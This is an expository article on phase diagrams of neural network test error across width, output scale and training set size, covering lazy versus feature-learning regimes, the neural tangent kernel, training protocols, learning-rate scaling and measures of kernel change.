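# Phase diagrams of generalisation error over network width, output scale and training set size

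## Two kinds of wide network and the quantities a diagram plots

A phase diagram of generalisation error shows how accurately neural networks predict new data at each combination of two settings, such as network size and the number of training examples. To make one, researchers choose a grid of values for both settings, train one or more networks at every grid point, measure the error on data not used in training, and colour the point by that error. They then draw lines where the networks' behaviour changes. The name comes from physics, where a phase diagram of water has temperature and pressure on its axes and lines between ice, liquid and vapour.

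*A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (Geiger, Petrini and Wyart, 2020) presents two phase diagrams, one for telling odd from even handwritten digits and one for sorting small photographs into two groups. The horizontal axis is the network's width, and the vertical axis is a rescaled version of a number that multiplies the network's output. Each point stands for 15 networks trained on 5,000 images. A black region at the left marks networks too small to fit their training images. In the coloured region to its right, a line separates two ways of learning and flattens out as width grows. Networks above the line behave like a fixed kernel method, an older and simpler kind of learning algorithm, while those below it change their internal features, meaning what their neurons respond to.

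A diagram can also use other pairs of axes. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks in the Lazy and Rich Regimes*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) plotted training set size against output scale for networks learning a polynomial, and put a cross at every point where they had trained networks.

### Networks, errors and ensembles

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the pixel values of an image, enters a first layer of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function σ(z) such as max(0, z), and passes the result, its activation, to the next layer. The final layer combines the activations it receives into an output. Most of the diagrams use fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every activation from the previous layer. The hidden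 layers, those between input and output, all have the same number of neurons, called the width, h.

Training begins from random weights, called the initialisation. Gradient descent then changes all the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss measures how badly the outputs match the labels on the training set, which has size P. In a task with two classes, the labels are +1 and −1, and the sign of the output is the prediction.

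The test error is the error on fresh examples from the same source as the training data. For classification, it is the fraction of examples the network gets wrong; for the polynomial task of Atanasov and colleagues, it is the mean squared difference between output and target. A learning curve plots the test error against P, with a new network trained at each value of P. Over the range that experiments cover, the curve usually follows a power law, P to the minus β, where β measures how much extra data helps. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart quote β values of about 0.3 to 0.5 for image classification and 0.06 to 0.09 for language modelling. Halving the error takes four times the data at β = 0.5 and about 20,000 times the data at β = 0.07.

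Two networks with the same width and training data give somewhat different outputs for new inputs if their initial weights differ. Averaging the outputs of an ensemble of such networks cancels much of this variation, and the test error of the averaged output is the ensemble error. It is generally lower than the typical error of the individual networks, so a reader has to check which of the two a map shows. The colours in the 2020 diagrams show ensemble error. Atanasov and colleagues plotted the error of individual networks and, in a second map, the fraction of that error that ensembling removes. Where that fraction is large, most of the error comes from random initialisation at finite width, and the networks are in the variance-limited regime.

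### The neural tangent kernel

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that gives the similarity of two inputs. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input x by adding up its similarities to the training inputs,

$$f(x)=\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} c_\mu\,K(x,x_\mu),$$

with coefficients c that make the formula match the training labels. Finding them means solving P linear equations, so there are no bad local minima to get stuck in, and theorists can often calculate the test error in advance. The cost is that the similarity cannot adapt to the task. If the labels depend on a few pixels and the kernel weighs all pixels alike, it goes on weighing them alike however many examples arrive.

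Neural networks turn out to have a kernel of their own. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined it from the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights w:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x').$$

This neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is large when the same weights influence the outputs at both inputs. It therefore measures how far a training step that corrects the output at x′ also shifts the output at x. When the steps are very small, the output at any input evolves as

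$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt}=-\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\Theta(x,x_\mu)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial f(x_\mu)},$$

where L is the loss. The equation holds at every width, but the NTK depends on the weights, which move, so in general Θ is a moving target. If it happens to stand still, the network is doing kernel regression. With a squared-error loss and an initial output of zero, training then ends at the kernel regression predictor for Θ.

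Jacot and colleagues proved that the NTK stays constant throughout training in one infinite-width limit, called the infinite-width kernel limit. In this limit, each layer divides its sums by the square root of the width, and the initial NTK approaches a fixed function that does not depend on the random draw of weights.

### Why one scaling freezes the kernel and another does not

A network with one hidden layer and a single number x as input shows the mechanism. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, worked through this case:

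$$\tilde f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt h}\sum_{i=1}^{h} v_i\,\sigma(w_i x),$$

where each v is +1 or −1 and stays fixed, and each w starts as a random number of order one. The derivative of the output with respect to one weight is of order 1/√h. The NTK sums h products of two such derivatives, so it is an average over neurons. Averages over many independent neurons settle to a definite value, which is why the initial kernel loses its randomness.

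Suppose training has to change the output by an amount of order one. If every weight moves by about 1/√h in a helpful direction, each neuron contributes 1/√h times 1/√h, or 1/h, and the h contributions add up to a change of order one, which is enough to fit the data. But in a network of 10,000 neurons, each weight has moved by only about 0.01, each neuron responds to its input almost as before, and the NTK has changed by about one part in a hundred. In the limit of infinite width, the NTK does not change at all. Jacot and colleagues made the same point about deep networks, where each activation moves less as width grows but the collective effect stays significant.

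If the prefactor is 1/h instead of 1/√h, each neuron has so little influence on the output that weight movements of order 1/√h would barely change it. The weights have to move by an amount of order one, however wide the network is. Neurons then respond to their inputs in new ways, and the NTK changes by a proportion that does not vanish with width. This is called the mean-field limit because the output is a plain average over neurons, so at large width one can describe how their density evolves instead of following each neuron, much as fluid mechanics replaces molecules by a density. The initial output also shrinks to zero as width grows, whereas under 1/√h it is a random function of order one.

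"Infinitely wide network" can refer to two different limits, depending on how fast the last layer's scale shrinks as neurons are added. Both limits are well defined and fit their training data.

### The output scale

The two limits are endpoints, and a diagram needs a setting that moves between them in networks of ordinary size. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, supplied it by putting an explicit factor α, the output scale, in front of the model. The experiments behind the diagrams use the centred form

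$$f(x)=\alpha\left[\tilde f_{w}(x)-\tilde f_{w_0}(x)\right],$$

where the tilde marks a network with the 1/√h scaling, w stands for the current weights and w₀ for the initial ones. The subtraction makes the starting output exactly zero. Without it, a large α would also magnify the random initial output; Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, found that training then failed to converge for α much larger than one.

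To fit a label of size one, the weights must move by some dw such that

$$1\sim\alpha\,\nabla_w\tilde f_{w_0}\cdot dw,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \|dw\|\sim\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The gradient does not depend on α, so when α is large, weight changes dw of order 1/α are enough to fit the data. The first correction to the linear approximation is of order α times dw squared, or 1/α, which is negligible for large α. The network therefore trains as if it were linear in its weights, and its NTK barely changes. Chizat and colleagues called this lazy training and proved the 1/α estimates for smooth models in general, including neural networks.

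Setting α to 1/√h changes the prefactor from 1/√h to 1/h, which is the mean-field scaling. Keeping α at one as width grows leads to the kernel limit. The value of α√h therefore determines, up to a constant, which regime a fully fitted network is in, and the 2020 diagrams plot it on the vertical axis.

Accounts differ on whether large α and large width produce laziness for the same reason. Chizat and colleagues measured how far a model is from lazy training by multiplying its initial misfit to the labels by the curvature of its output relative to the squared gradient. Liu and colleagues pointed out that a large α reduces the misfit, since it amounts to shrinking the labels, whereas width reduces the relative curvature, because the curvature falls as 1/√h while the gradient stays of order one. Under large α the whole weight vector moves a distance of about 1/α, but in a very wide network it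 still moves a distance of order one, even though each weight hardly changes. Liu and colleagues also showed that width alone does not guarantee laziness, because the NTK still changes during training if the network has a nonlinear function on its output or one narrow layer in the middle.

The objection is correct about the mechanism, but it affects the diagrams less than one might fear. Chizat and colleagues argued separately that a two-layer network with prefactor a(h) has a distance from laziness of at most about 1/√h + 1/(h·a(h)). Both terms vanish as the network widens if a(h) = 1/√h, but the second term stays at one at any width if a(h) = 1/h. Either route ends in a nearly constant NTK, and the experimenters measure the NTK.

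### From lazy training to a map

Chizat and colleagues found in their experiments that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, did worse when pushed into the lazy regime. They thought it unlikely that lazy training explained the successes of deep learning. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues varied α over eleven orders of magnitude at several widths, training 10 to 20 networks at each setting, and found that the better regime depended on the architecture and the data. The 2020 diagrams combine that result with earlier work on which networks can fit their data at all.

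In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe the division these experiments relied on, between lazy training and feature learning, as a central finding of the theory of wide networks. They also report wide acceptance that infinitely wide networks can learn features, which the kernel limit alone had seemed to rule out. They compare lazy training to the elastic stretching of a material, which leaves its atomic structure unchanged, and feature learning to plastic deformation, which rearranges it. They repeat an experiment from Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. At α√h = 0.1 the weights grow and gather around the three directions that matter, while at α√h = 30 they barely move, though the loss still falls.

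Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, distinguish the two regimes by their kernels. A lazy network performs kernel regression with a frozen NTK, while a feature-learning (or "rich") network has an effective kernel that evolves towards the target function. They say the regime depends on the learning rate as well as on initialisation scale and width, and they note that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. A single lazy-to-rich scale may be too coarse. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues for describing feature learning by the geometry of a network's internal representations, in particular how well training untangles the groups of inputs that the task has to separate. Two networks at the same height in a diagram could therefore have learned different kinds of features.

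### Phases and boundaries

A phase in these diagrams is a region where networks behave alike in some stated respect, such as all fitting their training data or all having NTKs that stay nearly constant. The boundaries between phases are of different kinds, and the plotted lines do not always make this clear.

The edge of the black region in the 2020 diagrams is a sharp transition between networks whose training loss reaches zero and networks whose loss does not. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart treat this fitting threshold as a line of critical points, like the density at which loose grains jam into a solid. The line between lazy training and feature learning marks a gradual crossover, and networks just above and just below it are nearly the same. They drew it where the change in the NTK over training equals the NTK's initial size. Choosing a different ratio of change to initial size would have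 moved the line without changing its shape much.

A theorem in Yang and Hu's *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) seems to contradict this. Their "dynamical dichotomy" covers a broad family of width scalings and applies to any infinite-width limit in which training neither blows up nor stays stuck at its starting point. Such a limit either learns features or is in the kernel regime, but never both. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the division to adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight. There, a nonlinear counterpart replaces the kernel regime.

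Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, shows how the two pictures are related. If the output scale shrinks with width h as h^(−r), where r runs from 0 (the kernel limit) to 1/2 (the mean-field limit), the relative change in the hidden activations scales as h^(r − 1/2). For r = 1/4, that is about 0.1 at a width of 10,000 and 0.01 at a width of 100 million, so behaviour varies smoothly with r at any practical width. At infinite width, the change is zero for every r below 1/2 and jumps to a finite value at r = 1/2.

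The jump occurs as the exponent r varies, and r describes a sequence of increasingly wide networks. The vertical axis of the 2020 diagrams is α√h, and holding it fixed as width grows keeps r at 1/2. The boundary between lazy training and feature learning therefore remains a gradual crossover even at the largest widths in the diagrams.

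## Training every network on the grid so that they can be compared

Two neighbouring points on a phase diagram should differ only in the settings on its axes. This is hard to achieve because raising the output scale α not only makes a network lazier but also magnifies its random starting output, speeds up training and lowers the largest stable step size. If experimenters ignore these side effects, the diagram mixes them with the effect of feature learning.

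In the founding experiments, Geiger and colleagues (2019, revised 2020) approximated training with infinitely small steps. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, who made the polynomial maps of 2022, used ordinary gradient descent and devoted their computing power to repeated runs.

| | Geiger and colleagues | Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 10,000 images of clothing in two groups | 30 to 10,000 random points on a sphere in 10 dimensions |
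| Loss | Smoothed hinge loss, divided by α² | Squared error |
| Step size | Adapts at every step | Fixed during a run, tuned for each α and width |
| End of training | Every training image correct by a set margin | Training loss of 10⁻⁶, or 30,000 steps |
| Values of α | Spread over 11 orders of magnitude | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 10 and 20 |
| Networks per setting | 10 to 20 initialisations | 20 initialisations on each of 20 training sets |

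### Making one point on the map

The first step is to draw a training set and fix the scale of its labels. The output scale is meaningful only relative to the labels, because with squared error, fitting labels of size two at output scale α is the same problem as fitting labels of size one at α/2. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues used polynomials of degree one to four along a single random direction of the input as targets. These polynomials differ in typical size, so the researchers divided each one by its root-mean-square value. Otherwise, the map for one degree would have been shifted along the output-scale axis relative to the map for another.

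The initial weights come from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the factors of 1/√h in each layer keep the signal entering each neuron at order one, whatever the width. If the signal grew or shrank with width, neurons in wide and narrow networks would operate on different parts of their nonlinear function, and comparisons along the width axis would mix this effect with that of width itself.

Next comes the subtraction of the initial output, for which the experimenters keep a frozen copy of the untrained network. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues worked out what a lazy network learns without this step. If f₀ is its initial output, training ends at

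$$f(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_{\mu,\nu}\Theta(x,x_\mu)\,[\Theta^{-1}]_{\mu\nu}\,\bigl(y_\nu-f_0(x_\nu)\bigr),$$

where Θ⁻¹ is the inverse of the P × P matrix of NTK similarities between training inputs. The last bracket holds the labels minus a random function. The network therefore performs kernel regression on noisy targets and then adds the random function back. The two contributions cancel at the training points but not between them, where the test examples lie. The noise grows in proportion to α. At α = 1,000, the network has to cancel a random function about a thousand times larger than its labels, so the error would rise towards the top of the map even on a task that suited lazy training perfectly. Geiger and colleagues ran both versions. The test errors agreed at small α, where the initial output is negligible, and at large α the subtraction lowered the error drastically.

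Setting the last layer's weights to zero would also make the starting output zero, but Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* that this changes the experiment. The earlier weights then have no influence on the output at the start, so only the last layer contributes to the initial NTK. The lazy limit becomes kernel regression with a different kernel, whose number of independent features grows with the width rather than with the much larger number of weights. Subtraction runs into rounding error deep in the lazy regime, where the weights move by about 10⁻⁶ or less. That is close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, which hides the difference between the two copies, so the experimenters had to switch to 64-bit numbers for their laziest networks.

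The division of the loss by α² equalises training speed. Geiger and colleagues minimised

$$\mathcal L(w)=\frac{1}{\alpha^2P}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\ell\bigl(f(x_\mu),y_\mu\bigr),$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example and f is the centred output, including its factor α. The gradient of f contains one factor of α, so the weights move at a rate proportional to α/α², or 1/α. Multiplying by α again gives the rate at which the output moves:

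$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\frac1P\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\nabla_w\tilde f(x)\cdot\nabla_w\tilde f(x_\mu)\;\ell'\bigl(f(x_\mu),y_\mu\bigr).$$

No α remains outside ℓ′, and the gradients of lazy networks stay at their initial values, so these networks all train at the same speed. Without the division, their speed would be proportional to α², and a grid spanning 11 orders of magnitude in α would span 22 in speed. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues instead divided the learning rate by α², which has the same effect in plain gradient descent.

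The correction does not make feature-learning networks train at the same speed. Geiger and colleagues found that the time these networks need to halve the loss shrinks in proportion to α√h, and that the loss then drops very suddenly. Because no single step size suits such a grid, their program chose a new one at every step, small enough that no output on the training set moved by more than 0.1, a tenth of the size of a label, and the gradient changed by no more than about 1%. Training then closely follows gradient flow, the path gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps, so the learning rate is not a variable in their map. When they made the limit on the gradient's change a hundred times stricter as a check, the outputs changed by less than one part in a thousand.

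Training must also stop at a comparable point for every network on the grid. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, provides no such point, because a network that already classifies every training image correctly can lower its loss further by enlarging its outputs. Training would therefore continue forever unless the experimenter picked a cut-off, and a fixed number of steps favours the networks that train fastest. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), is zero once the output lies on the correct side by a margin of one. Geiger and colleagues used a smoothed version and stopped when every training image had passed the margin. This happens after a finite time if the network is large enough to fit its data, but would never happen to the left of the fitting threshold.

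Finally, the experimenters repeat the training with new initial weights and record the errors. In their 2022 experiments, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues used 20 initialisations for each of 20 training sets, which gave 400 networks for every setting. The repeats over initialisations supply the ensemble error, and those over training sets show how much of the error depends on which training set was drawn. Geiger and colleagues varied only the initial weights, so their repeats cannot measure the effect of the data. Individual test errors are not enough to calculate an ensemble error, so Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues stored every network's predictions on 2,000 test points, along with its initial and final weights. The files took up about a terabyte.

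### What the two grids cover

The polynomial experiment combined 15 training set sizes, 6 widths from 30 to 2,150, 5 output scales and 4 polynomial degrees:

$$15\times6\times5\times4=1{,}800\ \text{settings},\qquad 1{,}800\times400=720{,}000\ \text{networks}.$$

The map's values of the rescaled output scale α√h run from about 0.5 to about 930, so it covers the lazy side well but stops near the start of the feature-learning side. The grid of Geiger and colleagues extends far into both sides, but almost all of it uses a single training set size of 10,000. It can show where lazy training gives way to feature learning, but it shows little about how the error changes with training set size, which was the question in 2022.

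The design called for 720,000 networks, but some were left out of the final map. When a run did not reach a training loss of 10⁻⁶ within 30,000 steps, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues kept it only if its training error was less than ten times its test error. Taken literally, this rule is lenient, since a network's training error seldom exceeds its test error. They may have meant that the training error had to be less than a tenth of the test error, which would have removed many more runs. Discarding runs can bias a point on the map, because the networks that fail to converge are not a random sample.

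Both groups relaxed their protocols for convolutional networks, which take longer to train. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues trained residual networks, a deep convolutional design, to tell animals from vehicles. They used P from 512 to 32,768 and α from 0.001 to 1, with five training sets of each size and ensembles of 20. They trained every network for 24,000 steps, which brought the training loss close to zero at nearly every setting. The members of an ensemble differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, so averaging them removed both kinds of randomness. The ensemble error here is therefore not quite the same quantity as in the polynomial experiment.

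### The learning rate as a hidden axis

Adaptive steps that follow gradient flow are too slow for large networks. Practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples and multiplies the gradient by a learning rate η. The best η depends on the output scale, so a map made with SGD has a hidden third axis. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues plotted that axis directly. Their horizontal axis is the feature-learning strength γ, which is the inverse of the rescaled output scale:

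$$\gamma=\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt h}.$$

Networks are lazy when γ is far below one, rich when it is near one, and what the paper calls "ultra-rich" when it is far above one.

The experimenters varied γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, with two values per decade. At each γ, they started with a very large learning rate, lowered it until training converged, and then tried smaller ones. They did this for fully connected networks, convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The training data included a million digits and several million small colour pictures, all generated by computer. A map for the digits took about 150 runs of 15 seconds each, or roughly 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

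The maps looked alike across architectures and datasets and depended mainly on the loss function. The table gives their boundaries up to constant factors, where T is the number of training steps and L is the number of weight matrices.

| | Lowest η that trains within T steps | Highest η, squared error | Highest η, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy (γ ≪ 1) | γ²/T | γ² | γ |
| Ultra-rich (γ ≫ 1) | γ/T | γ^(2/L) | γ^(2/L) |

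When lazy networks are trained with cross-entropy at learning rates between γ² and γ, the loss rises sharply in the first steps and later falls, because the weights have jumped to a flatter part of the loss surface. Researchers call this a catapult. With squared error, catapults occur only in a narrow band of learning rates near γ². The best learning rate scales as γ² for lazy networks and as γ^(2/L) for ultra-rich ones.

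A model with a single adjustable number reproduces these powers. Take a chain of L weights that all equal w, so that the output is w to the power L, start at w = 1, and train on one example with label one. After centring and division by γ, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(w)=\frac12\left(\frac{w^L-1}{\gamma}-1\right)^2,$$

and its minimum lies at w = (1 + γ)^(1/L). For small γ, the weight barely has to move. For large γ, it has to grow to about γ^(1/L). The curvature of the loss at the minimum is

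$$\mathcal L''=\frac{L^2}{\gamma^2}\,w^{2L-2}\approx\begin{cases}L^2\gamma^{-2}&\text{for }\gamma\ll1,\\ L^2\gamma^{-2/L}&\text{for }\gamma\gg1.\end{cases}$$

Gradient descent can settle into a minimum only if η is below two divided by the curvature, which gives the upper limits of γ² and γ^(2/L). The lower limit on the ultra-rich side comes from the start of training, when the gradient is of order 1/γ. Each step then moves the weight by about η/γ, so T steps move it by an amount of order one only if η is at least about γ/T.

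In a network with four weight matrices, the highest stable learning rate is about 0.0001 at γ = 0.01, about 1 at γ = 1 and about 10 at γ = 100, up to constants. If an experimenter tuned η at γ = 1 and used that value for every network, the lazy networks would diverge and the ultra-rich ones would train ten times more slowly than necessary. Extending the lazy rule γ² to γ = 100 would give a learning rate a thousand times too high. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues also tested two incorrect powers. Training diverged at the largest values of γ under γ^(3/L), and converged less efficiently under γ^(2/(L+1)).

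On the ultra-rich side, the two limits on the learning rate approach each other as γ grows, so the region where training works is a triangle. The limits meet when γ^(1−2/L) is about equal to T, and beyond that point no learning rate trains the network in T steps. Training for more steps moves the tip of the triangle to larger γ. In networks with one hidden layer, which have two weight matrices, both limits are proportional to γ and never meet. In the experiments, only these networks could train at arbitrarily large γ.

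Inside the triangle, the loss stays flat for a long time and then falls abruptly, sometimes in several steps. The network's features start to align with the task during the plateau, but a network stopped at that stage will seem to have learned nothing because its loss has not yet fallen. The first drop comes after a number of steps proportional to γ/η, and loss curves for different γ coincide early in training when time is measured in units of γ/η.

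With the right learning rate and enough steps, networks with large γ matched or beat those with γ = 1, and accuracy was often highest at large γ, though the gains became marginal beyond some point. In shorter runs, accuracy rose with γ and then fell, but the fall disappeared with more training. A grid with one learning rate and a fixed number of steps would therefore have shown an optimum at moderate feature learning and failure at larger γ, both caused by the training budget.

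The powers also depend on the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice for large models, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so dividing the loss by α² has almost no effect on the step. For Adam, the best learning rate scales as γ on the lazy side and γ^(1/L) on the ultra-rich side. In the 2022 image experiment, however, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues gave Adam the same initial learning rate of 0.001 at every α. Nearly all those networks fitted their training data, so the map does not show failed training. Some of the variation along its vertical axis could still come from the learning rate, and they did not sweep over η to rule this out.

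A later paper, *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), adopts these findings. It varies γ in networks that learn one task after another, and notes that the γ² rule is best only in the lazy regime.

### Large steps and noisy steps

The learning rate can change a network's regime as well as how fast it trains. *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2023) mapped the first few steps of training over learning rate, depth and width. It measured the learning rate relative to the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. If c is the learning rate times the initial sharpness, then on a simple bowl-shaped loss each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − c, so the distance shrinks when c is below two and grows when c is above two.

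Their map has four phases, in order of increasing c. In the sharpness reduction phase, loss and sharpness both fall from the start. In the loss catapult phase, the loss first rises while the sharpness falls. In the third phase, both rise before they fall, and in the fourth, training diverges. When c is well below two, the networks are effectively lazy, so a small learning rate alone can keep a network of moderate width close to its initial kernel early in training.

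The boundaries shift with the network's depth and width. The loss began to catapult at c = 2.8 in a convolutional network with 5 layers and a width of 512, and at c = 36.8 in one with 10 layers and a width of 128. At c = 10, the loss would catapult in the first network and fall smoothly in the second, so comparing their errors would mean comparing two kinds of training.

Centring cures this. When Kalra and Barkeshli subtracted the initial output, the learning rate at which the catapult began no longer depended on width or depth. A two-layer linear network trained to output zero shows why. At each step, its total curvature changes by

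$$\frac{\eta f^2}{h}\,(\eta\,\mathrm{tr}H-4),$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and tr H the total curvature. At moderate learning rates the change is negative, and it is larger in narrow networks. A narrow network with a nonzero starting output therefore flattens its surroundings in the first steps and tolerates a higher learning rate. An initial output of zero removes that early flattening. The subtraction in the protocols of 2019 and 2022 thus had a benefit beyond the one its users gave for it, since it also made step sizes comparable across widths.

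Random batches add noise to training, and its strength depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B. *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning* (Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart, 2023) maps performance over α and η/B for fixed training sets. Noise helped in some regimes and hurt in others, even with no limit on training time, which explains why earlier studies disagreed about its value. More noise and a smaller α both take a network out of the lazy regime, but they can have opposite effects on performance. Therefore, neither shifting a noiseless map up or down nor correcting α can convert it into a map made with noisy training.

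Sclocchi and colleagues concluded that noise acts by delaying the end of training, not by steering networks towards flatter minima. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports a broadly similar theoretical result for networks without nonlinear functions, whose loss falls in steps when the initial weights are small. Noise changes how long each step lasts, but the network still learns the strongest components of the target first. This result does not settle whether the order is equally robust in nonlinear networks.

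The most recent of these maps, in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (Park, Lucini and Aarts, 2025), uses η/B and the variance of the initial weights as its axes. At each setting, 100 small networks were trained for 100,000 steps. Each had hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons and was trained to imitate another network of the same shape, with only the weights between the hidden layers allowed to change. Training succeeded when both η/B and the initial variance were low, with test losses down to about 10⁻⁷. At high η/B, noise prevented convergence. At high initial variance, learning was extremely slow because the neurons used the tanh function, which is almost flat for large inputs and passes on almost no gradient.

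This map should not be laid over the earlier ones. Large initial weights saturate tanh neurons, whereas a large α multiplies the output without changing the neurons. Networks in the slow region that Park and colleagues call a jamming phase are stuck because of their initial weights, while the jamming transition in the maps of width concerns networks too small to fit their data. Their experiment kept width and training set size fixed, so it does not test the boundaries in those directions. They recommend starting with small weights and setting η/B just below the level at which noise takes over.

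### One pass or a fixed dataset

Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues used each training example only once, which is called online or single-pass training. The original grids reused a fixed set of P examples until the network fitted them. In single-pass training, the number of examples equals the batch size times the number of steps, so at a given batch size, an axis for the amount of data is also an axis for training time. The loss on each new batch also estimates the test error, because the network has not yet trained on those examples. There is no fixed set to fit and hence no fitting threshold, so a single-pass experiment cannot produce the black region at the left of the 2020 diagrams.

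The experimenters chose this setting because developers of large models rarely repeat their training data and it removes overfitting from the comparison. Noise also matters less in this setting. Changing the batch size over orders of magnitude left the average loss curve nearly unchanged, though smaller batches lowered the highest usable learning rate at large γ. In the fixed-dataset maps of Sclocchi and colleagues, by contrast, noise affected the final performance.

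In single-pass training, the disadvantage of very strong feature learning vanished when the runs were long enough. But on a fixed set of 10,000 images, Geiger and colleagues saw the test error rise greatly when α√h fell below about 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to γ above 10,000. Unfinished training cannot explain this rise, because every network trained until it classified all its training images with the full margin. Poor results at the feature-learning end of a single-pass map may mean only that training stopped too early, but on a fixed dataset they can persist however long training lasts.

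## Deciding whether a trained network has learned features

A lazy network and a feature-learning network can have the same test error, so the colour of a point on a phase diagram does not reveal its regime. Geiger and colleagues found an example when they reduced each image of a handwritten digit to its ten most important components. Fully connected networks trained on these ten numbers had nearly the same error in both regimes.

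In their 2022 polynomial experiments, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues found that feature-learning networks of width 1,000 had lower errors than the infinite-width kernel limit at intermediate training set sizes and higher errors at large ones. The two learning curves therefore cross, and where they do, a network that has learned features has the same error as a kernel that cannot learn any.

Feature learning can also increase the error. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, wrote the correct label into the first ten pixels of every training digit and a random label into the same pixels of every test digit. A network with all its layers trained came to rely on those pixels and did badly on the test digits. A network with only its last layer trained, which rules out feature learning, used the whole image and did better. Conversely,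 a lazy network can do well on a task that seems to call for features. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) notes that, given enough training data, a lazy network may succeed at judging whether two symbols are the same, because matching and non-matching pairs have different statistics.

### Comparing the network with a kernel

The predictions of a lazy network should match those of kernel regression, which in matrix form are

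$$f_K(x)=k(x)^\top K^{-1}y,$$

where y holds the training labels, and K and k(x) hold the similarities of the training inputs to each other and to x. An experimenter can put two different kernels into this formula: the infinite-width kernel, or the network's own NTK at initialisation, computed from its actual random weights.

A mismatch between a trained network and the infinite-width kernel can come from finite width as well as from feature learning. Lazy networks of finite width have higher errors than that kernel because their initial NTKs vary at random. Atanasov and colleagues found that averaging 20 such networks brought the error close to the kernel's. A network's own initial NTK contains the same random variation, so a mismatch with it points to a change during training. When Atanasov and colleagues plotted the network's predictions against those of its initial NTK, the two differed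 far more at α = 0.1 than at α = 20.

Comparing predictions is better than comparing errors, since two functions can be equally wrong at different inputs. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, found that regression with a kernel that does not account for training gave errors very close to those of NTK regression, so the two kernels could not be distinguished by their errors.

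### Measuring how the kernel changed

The remaining checks use the kernel itself. In the table, K₀ and K_f are the matrices of NTK similarities between test points before and after training, and y now holds the targets at those points. ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. A superscript c marks a matrix that has been centred by subtracting its row and column averages.

| Measure | Formula | Value for a lazy network |
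|---|---|---|
| Relative change | ‖K_f − K₀‖ / ‖K₀‖ | Near 0 |
| Normalised change | ‖ K_f/‖K_f‖ − K₀/‖K₀‖ ‖ | Near 0 |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Tr(K₀ᶜ K_fᶜ) / (‖K₀ᶜ‖ ‖K_fᶜ‖) | Near 1 |
| Alignment with the target | yᵀK_f y / (‖y‖² Tr K_f) | Same as for K₀ |

Geiger and colleagues used the relative change. Atanasov and colleagues tried all four kinds of measure on their polynomial task and kept only the alignment with the target. This is the share of the kernel's total weight that lies along the target, and it equals one only if the kernel is proportional to yyᵀ. The alignment rose clearly as α fell and as the training set grew.

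The other measures failed on this task. The raw change ‖K_f − K₀‖ responded more to how far the weights had moved than to anything related to the task. The normalised change and the CKA both stayed almost flat over the whole range of α and P. The target varied along a single direction of the input, so only a few directions of the kernel had moved, and the many unmoved ones dominated both measures. (The CKA formula in their appendix has a stray square root in the denominator, which would stop a kernel from having a CKA of one with itself. The table gives the standard form.)

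It is no accident that these two measures failed together. Apart from the centring, they contain the same information, because for any two matrices

$$\left\|\frac{K_f}{\|K_f\|}-\frac{K_0}{\|K_0\|}\right\|^2=2-2\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_0K_f)}{\|K_0\|\,\|K_f\|}.$$

### Size and direction

An example with 1,000 test points, half with target +1 and half with −1, shows how far the measures can disagree. At initialisation, each point has similarity 1 with itself and 0 with every other point, so the kernel K₀ is the identity matrix. Training multiplies the whole kernel by ten in one network, but only its component along the target vector y in another, which gives K_f = K₀ + 9yyᵀ/‖y‖² for the second network.

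| Measure | Whole kernel × 10 | Target direction × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change | 9 | 0.28 |
| Normalised change | 0 | 0.27 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.96 |
| Alignment with the target (0.001 before training) | 0.001 | 0.0099 |

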